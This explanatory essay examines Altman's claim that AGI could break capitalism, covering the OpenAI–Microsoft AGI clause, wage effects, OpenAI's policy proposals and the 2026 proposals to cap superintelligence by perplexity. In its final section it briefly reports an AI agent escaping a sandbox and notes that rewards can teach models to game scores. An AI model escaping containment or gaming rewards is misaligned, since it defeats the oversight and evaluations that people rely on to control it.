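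On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

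## AGI, safety and the claim that it could "break capitalism"

Al-Sibai reports that Altman told Forbes that creating AGI was "the thrust that drives all my actions". When Konrad asked how OpenAI's research mission fitted with its investors' money, Altman said he loved capitalism. He called it the best of the world's bad systems, "or the least bad one we found so far", and hoped people would find "a way better one". If AGI "really truly fully happens", he said, he could "imagine all these ways that it breaks capitalism". In that case OpenAI would "need something different", which Bove took to mean a different company structure.

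### How AGI could break capitalism

Altman did not describe any of these ways in the passages that Fortune and Futurism quoted. The most serious version of the idea concerns wages. Most households in a market economy live mainly on income from work. An employer will pay a translator $30 an hour only if nothing else does the job as well for less. If an AI system can do it for $3, the translator must accept something close to $3 or find other work.

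People who lost jobs to earlier machines could usually find other work, because each machine did only a few things. AGI, as OpenAI defines it, would outperform people at most paid work, including many of the jobs that displaced workers might move to. The economy could then produce much more while wages fell, and the extra income would go to whoever owned the AI, the chips and the power stations. Private property and markets would still exist, but most people could no longer earn a living through them.

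Altman made part of this argument himself in March 2026, at a conference held by the investment company BlackRock. He said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU" (the type of chip that runs most AI). *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes him as saying "I don't think anyone knows what to do".

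Competition might spread the gains without any new policy. If many companies sell equally good AI, its price should fall towards the cost of running it, and customers will get much of the benefit. Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* suggests that making intelligence as cheap as possible could do much to spread the gains, and raises the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. But low prices only help people with some income, and cheaper AI lowers the wage at which a person can compete with it.

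A more basic objection is that nobody knows what would count as AGI. Ben Recht called the idea "just silly" in January 2023, and Altman came to share some of the doubt. In 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and later "not a super-useful term", according to The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence*. OpenAI's definition leaves open which work counts and who judges the result. This is a serious problem for forecasting when AGI will arrive, but it matters less to the argument about wages, which only requires machines that do most jobs better and more cheaply.

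Altman also had a financial reason to talk about AGI, since a technology that could upend the economy sounds like a good investment. The Enlightened Spectator notes that the term has been central to billions of dollars of fundraising. His confidence is therefore poor evidence that AGI is near, but his financial interest has no bearing on how AGI would affect wages.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had to turn this vague idea into contract terms. Willison (2026) traces the wording from July 2019 onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. That month, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine imagined a scenario in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped returns and says "bye", and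 capitalism ends.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology stopped at AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when OpenAI had achieved it. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

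This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not announce a breakthrough and cut off its partner before it had the money to pay. But it was a very poor test of intelligence, since Microsoft made more than $100 billion in pretax profit in its 2024 financial year without AGI. A system that outperformed people at most jobs might also earn little if competitors sold something just as good.

Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. If the panel confirmed the claim, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 in any case. An outside panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, but the companies did not publish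 the criteria it would use. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI, so it had much less to lose from a declaration.

In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI would share revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Their conclusion is an inference, since OpenAI did not announce what happened to the panel, but it is a strong one because Microsoft's exclusive rights had also ended. The 2019 licence had treated AGI as the point where Microsoft's commercial claims would stop, but by 2026 both companies had arranged to keep doing business regardless of AGI.

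### Altman's later statements on AGI

Altman's own view of AGI changed in a similar way. Heath reported in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* that in late 2024 Altman guessed AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year. He told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", VentureBeat reported. Soon afterwards, posts by OpenAI employees added to rumours that the company had already achieved AGI, and Altman told people to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025).

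In December 2025, Altman proposed on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence. According to Windows Central, he suggested defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help. Yet in February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that the world was not prepared, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion that AGI had already passed.

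On 3 September 2026 Brockman said that AGI had arrived with a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) summarised this as "yes-ish" and complained that a computer still could not automatically get the columnist's mother home from the airport. Siegler was more struck by OpenAI's disclosure that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If that work accelerates, AI could increasingly improve itself, which Siegler thought was arguably far more important than any declaration that AGI had arrived.

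Brockman spoke about four months after the AGI clause ended. Under the previous terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have stopped if the panel had agreed. The timing does not show that OpenAI had been holding back, since Astra was a new model from the company's largest training run.

These statements make Altman's 2023 remark hard to assess. An AGI that goes "whooshing by" without changing the world much would not break capitalism. He may have changed his mind about how disruptive AGI would be, or he may have lowered his standard for what counts as AGI and now expect the larger changes from superintelligence. The words "really truly fully" in the 2023 remark are consistent with the second reading.

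### Jobs and ownership in 2026

If Brockman was right, AGI had existed for three months by December 2026 and capitalism was still working. That is only weak evidence against Altman's claim, because companies take time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and a system can outperform people at a job well before it replaces them.

Layoff announcements are poor evidence too. Altman said at the BlackRock conference that nearly all companies cutting jobs blame AI, whatever the real reason, and he has called the practice "AI washing", Lichtenberg reported. Managers may prefer telling investors that they are automating to admitting that sales are weak. Even if companies that use AI cut more jobs than others, they might have hired too many people or be in industries that were already shrinking. Better evidence would come from comparing similar workers whose jobs are more and less exposed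 to AI, or from a lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to wages.

Counting layoffs could also miss some of the effect, because it leaves out jobs that companies never create. Altman said that new startups were deliberately staying small and spending their money on computing instead. In India he had met entrepreneurs trying to build "zero person" companies that use AI to write software, handle legal work and answer customers. But these are anecdotes from someone who sells the computing, and many of the startups may fail or end up hiring.

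Altman expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years, though he had said that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer" because people would eventually invent new roles. He also predicted that GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, might fall as AI made things cheaper. If a legal document falls in price from $100 to $1, the recorded value of legal work drops even though clients get the same document. A fall in GDP before adjusting for prices would therefore not necessarily mean that people were worse off, although anyone whose wages fell faster than prices would be.

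The evidence about who owns the gains is clearer. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI's reported valuation rose roughly 43-fold, from $29 billion in January 2023 to about $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and its rival Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion. This wealth belongs to shareholders, including Microsoft, OpenAI's employees and its foundation, much as the argument about wages predicts.

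However, a valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and OpenAI was still losing money in 2025. Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so investors have in effect been subsidising them. Shareholders can also grow rich without anyone else's pay falling, and so far their gains look like capitalism working as usual. To support Altman's claim, those gains would have to come at the expense of wages, which valuations cannot show.

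### From profit caps to public policy

In January 2023 Altman thought OpenAI's structure would help to share the gains. He told Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, in an interview separate from the Forbes one, that the profit cap left the company with no incentive to "capture all of the infinite dollars out there". OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. In April 2026 it instead published a 13-page policy document asking Washington to tax profits from AI, create a wealth fund and introduce a four-day week, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*.

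These measures would address the problem more directly than a cap on one company's profits, because they would also apply to its competitors. They also cost OpenAI nothing until a government adopts them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the document was "a real improvement" on earlier ones and praised its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that OpenAI executives had led efforts by Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

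OpenAI also published new principles that April. They put less weight on AGI and more on who holds power, and they promise "universal prosperity", according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. Altman wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or power would be spread among people, TechRadar reported. In another 2026 statement, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that automating everything was "not the future we want", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. That is hard for a company trying to build AGI to guarantee, because employers will decide how much to automate once AGI exists.

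### Gradual release and the race between labs

Altman told StrictlyVC that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". In the short term he was more worried about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil", but he wanted much more safety research.

Altman planned to release AI gradually. People and governments could get used to a "very weak and imperfect system like ChatGPT" while the stakes were low, and OpenAI would improve it a little at a time. The alternative was to build in private and then "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". He thought it would be safest for the AGI era to start soon and unfold slowly.

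Critics replied that a popular release speeds up a race between companies. ChatGPT alarmed Google into rushing out its own chatbot and drew billions of dollars into competing projects. Anthropic had already trained a similar chatbot and was using it for research without releasing it, so a public release was not the only option. Once several companies are racing, none of them can set a gradual pace for everyone. Learning from mistakes also wouldn't work if one of them killed everyone.

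In OpenAI's defence, another company might well have started the same race. Developers had been able to build on the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months, and Altman had expected one of them to turn it into a chatbot. No one can know how much sooner the race began because of OpenAI's release. But Altman also welcomed competition, "at least until we get to AGI", and competition makes it harder for any one company to slow down.

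OpenAI later accepted much of the critics' reasoning. In November 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI approached the ability to improve itself. It also argued that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems they could not reliably control.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

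In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued from this that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

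On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

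Altman and Brockman think AI would need limits even if it shared human values, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This view goes much further than Altman's position in early 2023, when he hoped to make AI safe by improving it and releasing it step by step.

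The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). It measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

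OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those figures correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do, which would make it hard to know where to set a limit.

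Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan expects that if labs capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". This concern is worth taking seriously, partly because rewards can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

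OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came after pretraining. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow the company.

A cap might still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Labs would also have a strong reason to put more effort into everything the cap did not cover.

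Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a lab that could not demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop, but it is accurate until someone sets a numerical limit. Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so the same number would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kaplan's reply includes outside evaluators working inside the labs, whereas neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.
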